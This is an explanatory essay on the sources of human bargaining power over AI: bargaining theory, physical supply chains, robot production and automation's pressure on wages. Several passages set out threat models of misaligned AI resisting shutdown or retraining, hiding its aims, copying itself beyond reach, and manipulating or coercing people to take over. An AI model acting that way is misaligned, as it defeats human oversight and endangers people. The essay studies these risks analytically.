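# Sources of human bargaining power over AI and how automation may erode them

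## What does it mean for people to have bargaining power over AI?

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because of what each side gains from an agreement and loses without one. A hospital pays more to keep a surgeon it cannot replace, and a country with the only mine for a metal can charge its neighbours high prices. People have bargaining power over artificial intelligence (AI) in the same sense. Human crews build and repair the data centres that AI systems run on, customers supply the money, and governments can fine AI companies or order a shutdown. Each of these is a source of leverage, meaning something one party can withhold or inflict that the other cares about.

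Researchers disagree about whether people will keep their leverage. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that where AI complements human work, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". The philosopher Mohseni (2026) quotes him in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, but uses a formal model to argue that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable. Judging between them requires knowing who is bargaining with whom, and what bargaining theory predicts when one side comes to need the other less.

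### Two counterparties

People who talk about bargaining with "AI" can mean either of two parties, and the two respond to different things.

One possible counterparty is the people and firms that control AI: the companies that train and rent out models, the employers that use them, and the states that buy them. When an insurer replaces its claims staff with software, their dispute is with the insurer, which uses the software as a tool, much as earlier employers used looms. AI systems are property under present law, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the leaders of the companies that own them therefore control essentially every decision about them.

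The other counterparty is an AI system that acts on goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein treat such a system as a separate party from its owner because their interests can differ. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system would then fail to achieve its current goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Such systems are usually called "misaligned". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, applies the word to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

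Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives a mostly commercial explanation of where an AI system's goals would come from. Companies want systems that can carry out long plans without supervision, and a system that does this is pursuing goals in the only sense that matters here. Developers shape these goals by rewarding some behaviour during training rather than writing them in directly. The reward may not match what the developers wanted, or a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in new surroundings. Since energy, money and computing power help with nearly any goal, a system could end up competing with people for them even if its goals are ordinary.

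Mohseni infers an AI system's preferences from what it reliably does, a practice philosophers call the intentional stance, so none of this requires a claim about consciousness. A chess player does the same when she assumes that the program she is playing "wants" her queen. She needs that assumption to play well, whatever goes on inside the machine. Similarly, corporations own property, sign contracts and pursue profit, though hardly anyone supposes that they feel anything. The stance does require behaviour consistent enough to predict, and how far present systems meet that standard is an open question. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. This is evidence of goal-directed behaviour in those tests, but weaker evidence of aims that hold across situations.

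People can also bargain without meeting. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defined bargaining as any situation in which one side's success depends heavily on what the other side decides, and he included silent moves such as occupying or leaving a piece of ground. By this definition, a company bargains when it keeps a human check in its software because it expects a union to object, and an AI system bargains when it keeps paying human repair crews because it cannot mend its own servers. To apply bargaining theory, Mohseni requires only that the parties' preferences can differ, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the way they divide resources depends on what each would have if cooperation stopped. Goldstein means his analysis to cover an AI side that is one very capable system, a swarm of copies, or a corporation made up of different AIs.

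The distinction matters because the same source of leverage can work against one party but not the other. A boycott hurts a company that depends on sales, but it hurts a misaligned system only to the extent that the system needs the money. The owners, who oppose workers in a wage dispute, would often side with the public against a system they no longer controlled.

### How bargaining theory divides a gain

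The standard theory begins with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Two parties can both do better by cooperating than by doing nothing, and they can share the benefit in more than one way. Nash wanted to know how much each should expect to get.

Nash started from what happens if the parties do not cooperate, which is each side's fallback (or "disagreement point"). He measured every possible deal by how much each party gains over its fallback. He then set conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally, which is how Nash expressed equal bargaining skill. He proved that only one rule meets these conditions. Under it, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains.

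Nash's example has Bill and Jack swapping possessions without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher one. The gains are unequal because the goods can't be divided. If the two could also pay each other, they would pick the swap with the largest total gain, which is 18, and use cash to even it out at 9 each. With payments allowed, Nash's rule therefore gives each side its fallback plus half of what agreement adds.

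Take a worker who produces 100 for a firm. Without the job she would have 20, from savings, odd jobs or state benefits. Without her the firm would have nothing. Agreement adds 80, each side takes 40 of it, and the wage is 60. (In Nash's terms, $w = 60$ is the wage that maximises $(w - 20)(100 - w)$.)

Now suppose the firm could replace her with a machine that would bring in 50 after its cost. She still produces 100, and the firm still prefers to employ her. But its fallback has risen from 0 to 50, so agreement adds only $100 - 20 - 50 = 30$. Each side takes 15, and the wage drops to 35. The firm never buys the machine, so a count of jobs lost to automation would stay at zero even though 25 has shifted from the worker to the firm. If the machine improves until it would bring in 80, agreement no longer adds anything to share, and the firm is as well off without her.

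Real parties are seldom equally placed, and Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out what follows if one keeps Nash's other conditions and drops symmetry. The parties then maximise a weighted product, $(\text{worker's gain})^{1-p} \times (\text{firm's gain})^{p}$, where a larger $p$ favours the firm. With money available, the worker's share of the gain is simply $1-p$. If that is a quarter, her wage is 40 before the machine appears and 27.5 once it would bring in 50. (Economists often call $p$ itself "bargaining power", a narrower use of the phrase, since it leaves out the fallbacks.)

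$p$ can stand for patience. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay. The more patient side gets more. When offers follow one another quickly, a worker who discounts the future at three times the firm's rate gets a quarter of the gain.

The same survey seriously complicates the machine example by distinguishing what a party has while talks drag on from what it could get by walking out. In the turn-taking models, an alternative that a party can use only by walking out has no effect unless it beats what that party would get anyway. If the 20 is what the worker lives on during the standoff, the firm would keep 40 after paying her 60, so a machine worth 30 is not a credible threat and her wage stays at 60. If the machine is worth 50, the firm must get at least 50, so it pays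 her 50, not 35.

| What the machine would bring the firm | Wage if the machine counts as the firm's fallback | Wage if the firm must walk out to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 70 | 25 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |

Which column applies depends on how talks end. If they might collapse for reasons neither side controls, leaving the firm with the machine, the machine's value belongs in the fallback and the middle column is closer. If the firm would turn to the machine only after a deliberate exit from the talks, the right-hand column is closer. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions on people bargaining in a laboratory, and the walk-out rule did well against the conventional one. The question is still open, though, because the survey mentions a rival model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with strikingly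 different results, and describes the discrepancy as worrying.

Both columns end at 20. In the middle column, the wage falls from the beginning by half the value of each improvement in the machine. In the right-hand column, the wage doesn't change until the machine is worth more than 40, and then it falls by the full value of each further improvement. If wages are set in practice as they are in the right-hand column, a long period in which automation doesn't seem to harm workers is poor evidence about what will happen next.

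### Dependence and the power to impose costs

The worker's leverage described so far comes from the firm's dependence on what she supplies. If she withdraws it, the firm has only what it can manage alone. The other form of leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off than it would be on its own. Schelling distinguished ordinary haggling, which seeks gains over the status quo, from bargaining that rests on threats of damage, such as strikes, boycotts and extortion.

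Nash's 1950 theory left out such threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent. His sequel, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), included them. In the sequel, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and those commitments determine the fallbacks from which the two then bargain. A threat therefore works by lowering the other side's fallback, and a good one never has to be carried out. Schelling remarked that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. Making a threat credible is hard, because the other side may reasonably ignore it if carrying it out would hurt the party making it.

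In the example where the machine brings in 80, the firm no longer depends on the worker. Suppose she and her neighbours can persuade the city to hold up the machine's permit, which would cost the firm 20 and cost them nothing. The firm's fallback falls to 60, agreement again adds 20, and an equal split gives her 30 instead of 20. She has leverage even though nobody needs her work. But the firm now keeps 70, and it would have 80 if she and her neighbours did not exist. Mohseni makes the same point about AI. If a relationship rests only on the losses people can impose, it is not mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without them. The stronger party therefore always has a reason to remove the threat. A firm can lobby to change permit law, and a misaligned AI system might look for ways to make itself impossible to switch off.

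### Fallback and pre-AI baseline

Bargaining guarantees each side only its fallback, what it would get without a deal. People who decline what AI offers often cannot carry on as before, so their fallback can be much worse than their pre-AI baseline, or how well off they were before advanced AI.

The worker earned 60 before the machine and accepts 35 afterwards because her alternative is 20. Both sides agree to the deal voluntarily and are better off than with no deal, but she is still 25 worse off than before the machine.

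Between people and AI systems the gap could be much larger. Goldstein borrows a model from the study of war, in which each side's fallback is its chance of winning everything, less the cost of fighting. Say that there are 100 units of resources and that people hold all of them before AI. Later they would have a 30% chance of winning a conflict with AI systems, and fighting would cost each side 10. People's fallback is then 20 and the AI systems' is 60. Any division that leaves people with between 20 and 40 is better for both than war, and an equal split of the gain gives people 30. There is no fighting, and people have lost 70 units. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find the same pattern between states: when both sides know how strong each is, a division in proportion to military strength is one that both prefer to war. Peace, then, is no evidence that the terms are good. (Goldstein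 himself confines the model to AI of roughly human power. With a very large gap the stronger side risks almost nothing by fighting, and he compares the case to people stepping on ant-hills.)

People's fallback can get worse without violence or even hostility. Mohseni notes that AI systems that outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave them with less if cooperation ended. He also grants that if an AI can get what it wants without touching anything people have, their fallback stays at the baseline and they lose nothing. A smaller share can also be worth more. If AI halved all prices, the worker's 35 would buy what 70 used to, and she would be better off than she was with 60. Whether people end up above the baseline depends on the combined effect of these changes and on whether today's terms last, since a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep them. People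 could also end up well above the baseline while nearly all the gains from AI went to someone else, so clearing it does not make an outcome fair.

### Three sources of leverage

People's leverage over AI comes from physical capability, labour and market position. Physical capability is what people can do that machines cannot yet do, such as building power stations and replacing failed parts, along with the ability to cut the power. Labour is the work that firms and states pay for. In the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund's account, as The Regulatory Review summarises it, workers are strong when other jobs are easy to find and their leaving would cost the employer a lot. She argues that technology weakens workers by giving the employer a substitute. Market position is what people hold as customers, owners and suppliers. These sources overlap, and an electrician at a data centre who owns shares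 in the company has all three. But people do not hold this leverage as a single group. Mohseni shows that when several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they bid one another down until each gets only what it would have without a deal, however great the AI's need. A data centre might not last a month without electricians, but a thousand electricians competing for its contracts would still have little leverage unless they agreed to bargain together.

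## What physical work do AI systems still depend on people to do?

AI systems need chips, buildings and electricity, and in 2026 people still do much of the work of providing and maintaining them. Some of this work would give people leverage faster than the rest. If construction crews stopped work tomorrow, existing systems would keep running but would stop growing. If repair crews stopped, capacity would shrink as parts failed. If the power stations stopped, the servers would go down as soon as their backup generators ran out of fuel.

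### From the mine to the server

AI systems run on computers whose raw materials people still help to mine and smelt. In *The Planetary Factory*, Neel traces these materials to equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, indebted small-scale miners digging cobalt around Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and rural migrants in aluminium smelters in China and Indonesia. Driverless trucks already haul ore at some large mines, but the remaining work is scattered across the world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that even if robots do 99% of a job, someone has to be on site for the other 1%, so a mine in Chile would still need someone in Chile.

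Fabrication plants, or fabs, then turn silicon into chips. The leading manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), relies on diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from a single Dutch company, according to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay no attention to those engineers behind the curtain* (2025). Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work inside fabs. People are still needed because the machines break and because much of the knowledge that keeps a fab running is tacit, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies can profit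 by training AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could recover it by trial and error. Neither has much evidence yet, and Cotra would like someone to map how much of TSMC's work machines do now.

The numbers for construction and power are better. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that each megawatt of data-centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled labour, plus another 6 to build the generating capacity that supplies it. A one-gigawatt campus and its power supply would therefore take about 11,000 person-years. Electricians alone work around 1,800 hours per megawatt. CSIS expects AI to require 63,000 to 140,000 skilled tradespeople beyond normal growth in the United States by 2030, depending on whether investment slumps or keeps climbing.

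These estimates are rough. The labour-market firm Chmura cites a study that puts peak construction staffing at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, over 18 to 36 months per building. Five person-years per megawatt fits those figures only near the top of both ranges, so CSIS may be overestimating.

There is little doubt that labour is short. ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* reports a trade association's estimate that US construction needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026, its lowest projection since 2021. Data centres have nonetheless kept taking on electricians, and an economist quoted by EnergyNow (2026) says the most urgent projects pay them significantly more. Electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of a data centre's construction costs, according to the electricians' union (Fortune, 2026). CSIS notes that labour costs little compared with hardware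 and energy, but that a data centre left idle for lack of electricians can strand hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Electricians can therefore hold up investment worth far more than their pay, and because an apprenticeship takes four to five years, employers cannot replace them quickly.

Once a data centre is running, people repair it and the networks around it. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) counts roughly 600 submarine cables, which carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents. Lee mentions technicians who climb telephone poles and work through crawl spaces to connect fibre on land. Automation has gone furthest in logistics. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

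Nobody has a good count of the people in this chain. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, but says she doesn't know the number.

### What robots can do

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, by IFR's count. Most of them repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on every car. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, looked instead at robots that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do, and asked how well the best robot for each task performs outside edited demonstrations. Their results for industrial work, as of February 2026, were:

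| Task | Stage | What robots had managed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing goods of varied weight and fragility | Commercial use | Over 99% reliability in warehouses, at close to human speed or faster |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accuracy over an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the laboratory | Plugging connectors into exposed ports; no attempt at the full task |
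| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in the laboratory | Opening locks they had probably trained on, about five times slower than a person |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Positioning one type of plank while a person did the screwing |

The cable task is the closest of these to repairing a server, which also involves cramped spaces, poor visibility and flexible parts. There has been progress on parts of this work. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. But Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining, and few demonstrations test it. Transfer matters less in a warehouse, which can be arranged around its robots, than on a construction site, which changes every day. Construction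 machines mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or surveying.

Humanoid robots attract attention because they could in principle fit into workplaces designed for people. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim of more than 40,000 by the head of a Chinese industry body.

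Shipments are a poor measure of useful work. Marco Wang, of the research firm Interact Analysis, found that only about 10% of the humanoid robots made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. AgiBot, the largest maker, has over 300 robots performing and giving tours at a Chinese theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores. In its most industrial job, a wheeled robot inspects tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang.

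Price is becoming less of an obstacle to using robots for physical work. Fortune (2026) put the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, against production costs of $90,000 to $100,000 for Western pilot models, and Unitree's G1 sells for $13,500. A low price is less of an advantage if the robot is slow. Rivière and Denain say robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but can work 20 hours a day. In a 20-hour day, a robot would do what a person does in just under seven hours if it worked at a third of human speed, or in two hours if it worked at a tenth.

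Training data is a harder problem. Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of how to grip, push and twist things. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortage as a traditional bottleneck that open datasets are starting to relieve. Simulation also helps, though robots trained in it often behave incorrectly in the real world. To address the shortage, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids and have them practise, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

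Tesla also has trouble with its robots' bodies. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2026 that the hand was the main design issue. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal. He also wants to be sure that a robot won't wear out after a month. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate. He expects deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027.

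AI has improved much faster at computer-based work than at physical work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Over the same period, the evidence shows a jump in robot shipments, but not in the range of jobs robots finish reliably.

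Part of the reason is that a company can copy a working program and run it wherever it has chips, but it has to build each additional robot. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the text that AI models process in a day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes, and estimates about 7 million "digital workers" for the tasks that models of the GPT-5 generation could do.

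### Could AI keep itself going?

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for when AI systems would stop depending on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. No machines are close to this in 2026. Robots would have to repair the power grid and the data centres to keep existing systems running. For the AI population to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations.

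Cotra's test depends on what AI actually runs, not only on what it could run. If people keep the job of maintaining power stations, AI still depends on them, even if it could do the job itself. In principle, people could preserve some leverage by choosing not to hand over certain work. Cotra doubts they will, because she expects firms throughout the chain to automate as fast as they can, with regulation and culture delaying them by no more than a couple of years.

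Cotra thinks AI self-sufficiency is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about why today's robots are not more useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software. If she is right, better AI could get much more out of existing robot bodies, and manufacturers would only have to build more of them. Lee blames the hardware and compares today's robots with sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years before the debate and still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs. He expects firms to pair cheap specialised machines with a person who carries parts and fixes breakdowns, which could leave people doing the last 1% of the work for a long time.

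Tesla's difficulties with fingers and wear support Lee's view. But software has often made up for crude hardware, and Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them. Cotra also sees a route without humanoids, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work to develop tiny self-replicating machines. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

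### How fast could robots multiply?

Even if robots become able to do most manual work, factories will still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how soon factories could do so. Humanoid output was about 16,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and few buyers want the robots for productive work. They instead examine what would limit a manufacturer that had unlimited money.

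The scarcest component of a humanoid robot is the reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Current world production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought reducers. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and over two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

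The early stages of replacing human labour would still depend on human labour. By one estimate, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to staff them. This estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build robots.

Even 3 million a year is slow beside a workforce of tens of millions. At that rate, manufacturers would take ten years to make 30 million robots. If output doubled every year after 2030, they would make that many by the end of 2033. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore compatible with these figures, but only if useful robots arrive soon and production keeps accelerating. (A pause that covered AI training but left robotics alone would let this part of the process continue.)

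The research group Forethought expects physical production to accelerate in what it calls an "industrial explosion". Forethought and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* both argue that the supply of workers has always limited physical production because nobody can manufacture more of them, and that this limit will disappear once robots can make robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing assembles things atom by atom. They also consider the case for an economy that doubles every week.

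Speeds like that come from an assumption about learning. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, as experience made production cheaper. Suppose the stock first takes $T$ years to double, and the growth rate doubles after every $n$ doublings of the stock. The first $n$ doublings take $nT$ years, the next $n$ take half as long, and so on:

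$$nT + \frac{nT}{2} + \frac{nT}{4} + \dots = 2nT$$

If $T$ is one year, growth would reach a physical limit within two years when $n = 1$, and within ten years when $n = 5$. The formula doesn't identify the limit, and the result depends heavily on $n$, which nobody has measured for robots that build robots. One reader of the essay objected that it allows too short a doubling time for solar-powered factories. A factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected the energy needed to build the copy, however clever the robots are.

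### Switching AI off

People can stop AI as long as it runs on hardware they can reach. This leverage doesn't depend on anyone's labour being hard to replace, and it is strongest while the hardware is concentrated. Globaia describes millions of AI chips at a few thousand sites worldwide, each with large and conspicuous power needs. Shutting down a site threatens the owning company's revenue and any misaligned system running there.

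People who run and power data centres have less leverage over an AI system that can copy itself to other computers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus in which an AI model breaks into computers and uses their graphics processors to run itself and work out how to infect more. Cutting the power to its maker's data centre would not stop such a program. A system that needs thousands of specialised chips could run in fewer places, but governments would still have to act together to shut it down, since a copy would keep running in any country that refused.

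The other limit is that people may be unable to do without the service. Suppose a company's AI does the public 20 units of harm, and switching it off would end the harm but also end services worth 5 units. The public would be 15 units better off, so the company has to take the threat of a shutdown seriously. If hospitals, payment systems and the power grid came to run on the same AI, the lost services might be worth 60 units. A shutdown would then leave the public 40 units worse off, and the company could ignore the threat. The threat becomes credible again if the public can switch off one provider while others take over its work, or if people have kept the means to run essential services by hand.

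A misaligned system that threatened people's lives might cause harm far exceeding 60, which would justify a shutdown. However, it would be difficult to recognise the danger in time, because such a system might conceal its aims or spread copies of itself before people acted.

### Does dependence on some people give power to people in general?

An AI that depends on people for physical work needs only some of them to cooperate. It could pay them, persuade them, or deceive them about whom they were working for. Often it wouldn't need to deceive them. A bauxite miner in Guinea doesn't know which aluminium will end up in a server, so miners can't refuse to supply AI without refusing to supply everyone else.

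Cotra accepts much of this objection. She notes that AI systems could manipulate or coerce some people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, and could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Slavery is a precedent, since slave owners often relied entirely on the work of people who had almost no say in how they lived. Cotra's definition does imply that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also cause its own collapse, which gives such a system a reason to keep people alive but not to treat them well.

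The strength of the objection depends on how many people the AI needs. If it needs tens of millions, spread over many countries, it can't recruit them secretly, and governments and unions can intervene in many places. They still have to act together, because suppliers who compete with each other lose their leverage. If it needs only a few thousand, Cotra thinks a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern for takeover scenarios. Everyone else could refuse to cooperate without making a difference. For this reason, she would like researchers to track how many people AI systems need.

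Workers' bargaining power depends on their skill as well as their numbers. Cotra asked Lee about a stage at which AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he put the workforce at tens of millions and doubted that they would accept it. This stage resembles the first phase of Forethought's industrial explosion. It would also undermine the electricians' position, which rests on an apprenticeship of four to five years. If guidance through an earpiece could supply most of what an apprentice learns, employers could replace an electrician with almost anyone willing to follow instructions, and workers could lose much of their leverage while AI still depended on millions of them.

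## How much leverage do workers have now, and how does the threat of automation reduce it?

An employer who loses one worker can usually hire another, so most people gain little by threatening to leave. The electricians who build data centres are an exception, because they are scarce and take years to train. Estlund, in *Losing Leverage*, compares what an employer loses when a worker leaves, including the expense of finding and training a replacement, with what the worker loses, including the time and pay lost to a job search. She thinks most workers have more to lose than their employers, though a labour shortage can change this quickly. Late in the COVID-19 pandemic, even people without scarce skills could hold out for better terms.

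Workers who are easy to replace one at a time can be hard to replace all at once, which is why they strike. The force of a strike comes from the output it stops, and a few people can sometimes stop a great deal. Suppose twenty crane operators are the only people able to unload ships at a port that employs a thousand. If the twenty walk out, the port loses the output of the whole thousand, while the strikers give up only twenty people's wages. (This is leverage over employers. A strike would trouble an AI system with goals of its own only if the system needed what the strikers produce.)

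The port can break the strike by hiring twenty other operators. Since 1938, US law has let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, which almost no other advanced democracy allows. Employers have used or threatened this more often since the 1970s, and Estlund thinks it helps explain why strikes over private-sector contracts have almost disappeared.

### Replacement as a threat

Estlund argues that outsourcing and automation both weaken workers by giving employers other ways to get work done. In the mid-twentieth century, companies such as General Motors and AT&T employed most of their workers directly, including the least skilled, and paid them fairly well. Since the 1970s, large firms have moved much of their cleaning, security and manufacturing to contractors who compete on price. A cleaner at one of these contractors bargains with a company that has little profit to share.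 Automation gives employers another option. An investment banker whom Estlund quotes describes chief executives asking whether they can automate a job, then whether they can outsource it, then whether they can give it to an independent contractor.

Employers can benefit from these options without using them. Firms without unions sometimes raise pay to discourage their staff from forming one, so a union can help people who never join. Estlund thinks the threat of replacement similarly helps employers, because workers settle for less when they know the employer could manage without them. She offers this as a hypothesis because, as a legal scholar, she lacks the tools to test it.

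Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco have tried to measure the effect. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model an economy in which each firm with an unfilled job learns every quarter what it would cost to automate that job. If the machine is worth the money, the firm buys it and stops looking for a worker. Otherwise it advertises. When it finds someone, the two bargain under Nash's rule with equal weights, so both sides gain the same amount:

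$$J^e - J^v = S$$

$J^e$ is what a filled job is worth to the firm, $J^v$ is what an empty one is worth, and $S$ is what the worker gains by taking the job instead of staying unemployed. The empty job is the firm's fallback, and it has some value because the firm might fill or automate it later. When machines get cheaper, $J^v$ rises, and the wage has to be lower to keep the firm's gain from hiring, $J^e - J^v$, equal to the worker's gain, $S$.

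The mechanism is the same as in the earlier example, where the option to buy a machine let a firm cut a worker's wage from 60 to 35 without buying it. But that firm could get the machine as soon as talks failed, while the firms in Leduc and Liu's model only might get one. In their model, firms fill 71% of vacancies within a quarter and automate 9.6% of the rest, so an empty job has about a 4% chance of ending up with a machine. At those odds, a machine worth 50 would add at most 2 to the firm's fallback and lower the wage by at most 1. The model may understate the threat because it leaves out new technology that takes over work people are already doing.

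Even a small threat can matter if it grows at the right moment for employers. Workers normally have most leverage in a boom, when firms compete to hire them. But a boom also makes machines more profitable, so in the model the chance of automation rises just as workers should be getting stronger. Pay goes up by less than it otherwise would, and firms create more jobs. (They create more partly because a job that nobody fills can still go to a machine, so the option to automate can hold down wages and unemployment together.)

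Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018. When they then held the chance of automation at its average, the number of vacancies per unemployed person became 36% less volatile relative to wages. This ratio measures how much firms adjust hiring instead of pay over the business cycle. The 36% is not an estimate of lost wages, and because Leduc and Liu held the threat of automation steady rather than removing it, their result doesn't show what workers would earn if firms couldn't automate.

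In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, Leduc and Liu (2019) report that the labour share of US business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In an earlier version of their model, the share would have ended 2018 at around 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so changes in automation would account for about half of the fall. This estimate includes the effect of machines that firms installed as well as the effect on bargaining.

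There is little direct evidence on how the threat of automation affects wages. Leduc and Liu compared US industries between 1985 and 2019, using the falling price of computers as a stand-in for cheaper automation. Wages in industries with more easily automated tasks fell relative to wages in other industries. On their main estimate, halving computer prices would lower wages by about 0.06% in the first quarter in the most automatable industry relative to the least automatable. Their equation has wages adjusting very slowly, so the effect could grow to about 3% over several decades, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on heavily. It also doesn't separate the threat of automation from its actual use, since firms buy more computers when computers get cheaper.

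### A worse job instead of no job

AI could also reduce workers' leverage in jobs it doesn't automate. Employers often can't see how carefully people work, so some pay more than workers could get elsewhere, on condition that the work turns out well. This extra pay, which economists call a rent, gives workers something to lose by coasting. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Coasting then becomes more tempting, and the employer must either pay more to prevent it or stop asking for care, which removes the reason to pay a rent.

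Take an analyst whose reports are worth 100 to a firm if they are good and nothing if they are bad. If she takes care, which costs her 30 in effort, the report is always good. If she coasts, which costs her 10, it is good 60% of the time. The firm pays a wage $w$ only for good reports. Care leaves her with $w - 30$ and coasting with $0.6w - 10$ on average, so she takes care only if the wage is at least 50. In general the wage must satisfy

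$$w \geq \frac{c_H - c_L}{1 - q}$$

where $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of high and low effort and $q$ is the chance that low effort succeeds. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of care to 28 and the cost of coasting to 4. The firm would have to pay 60 to get careful work. Alternatively, it could offer a flat wage just high enough to keep her, and accept that 40% of reports will be bad. Its choice depends on her fallback.

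| Analyst's fallback | Wage before AI | Wage after AI | Her pay minus effort, before and after | Firm's profit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 9 | 20, then 5 | 50, then 51 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 | 20, then 10 | 50, then 46 |
| 18 | 50 | 60 | 20, then 32 | 50, then 40 |

The same tool raises the pay of the analyst with a good alternative and cuts most of the wage of the one without. They earned the same before AI, so their pay didn't show how exposed they were. Fahn and colleagues also find that the shift to bad jobs can reinforce itself. As firms switch, workers have less to gain by looking elsewhere, which makes bad jobs attractive to more firms.

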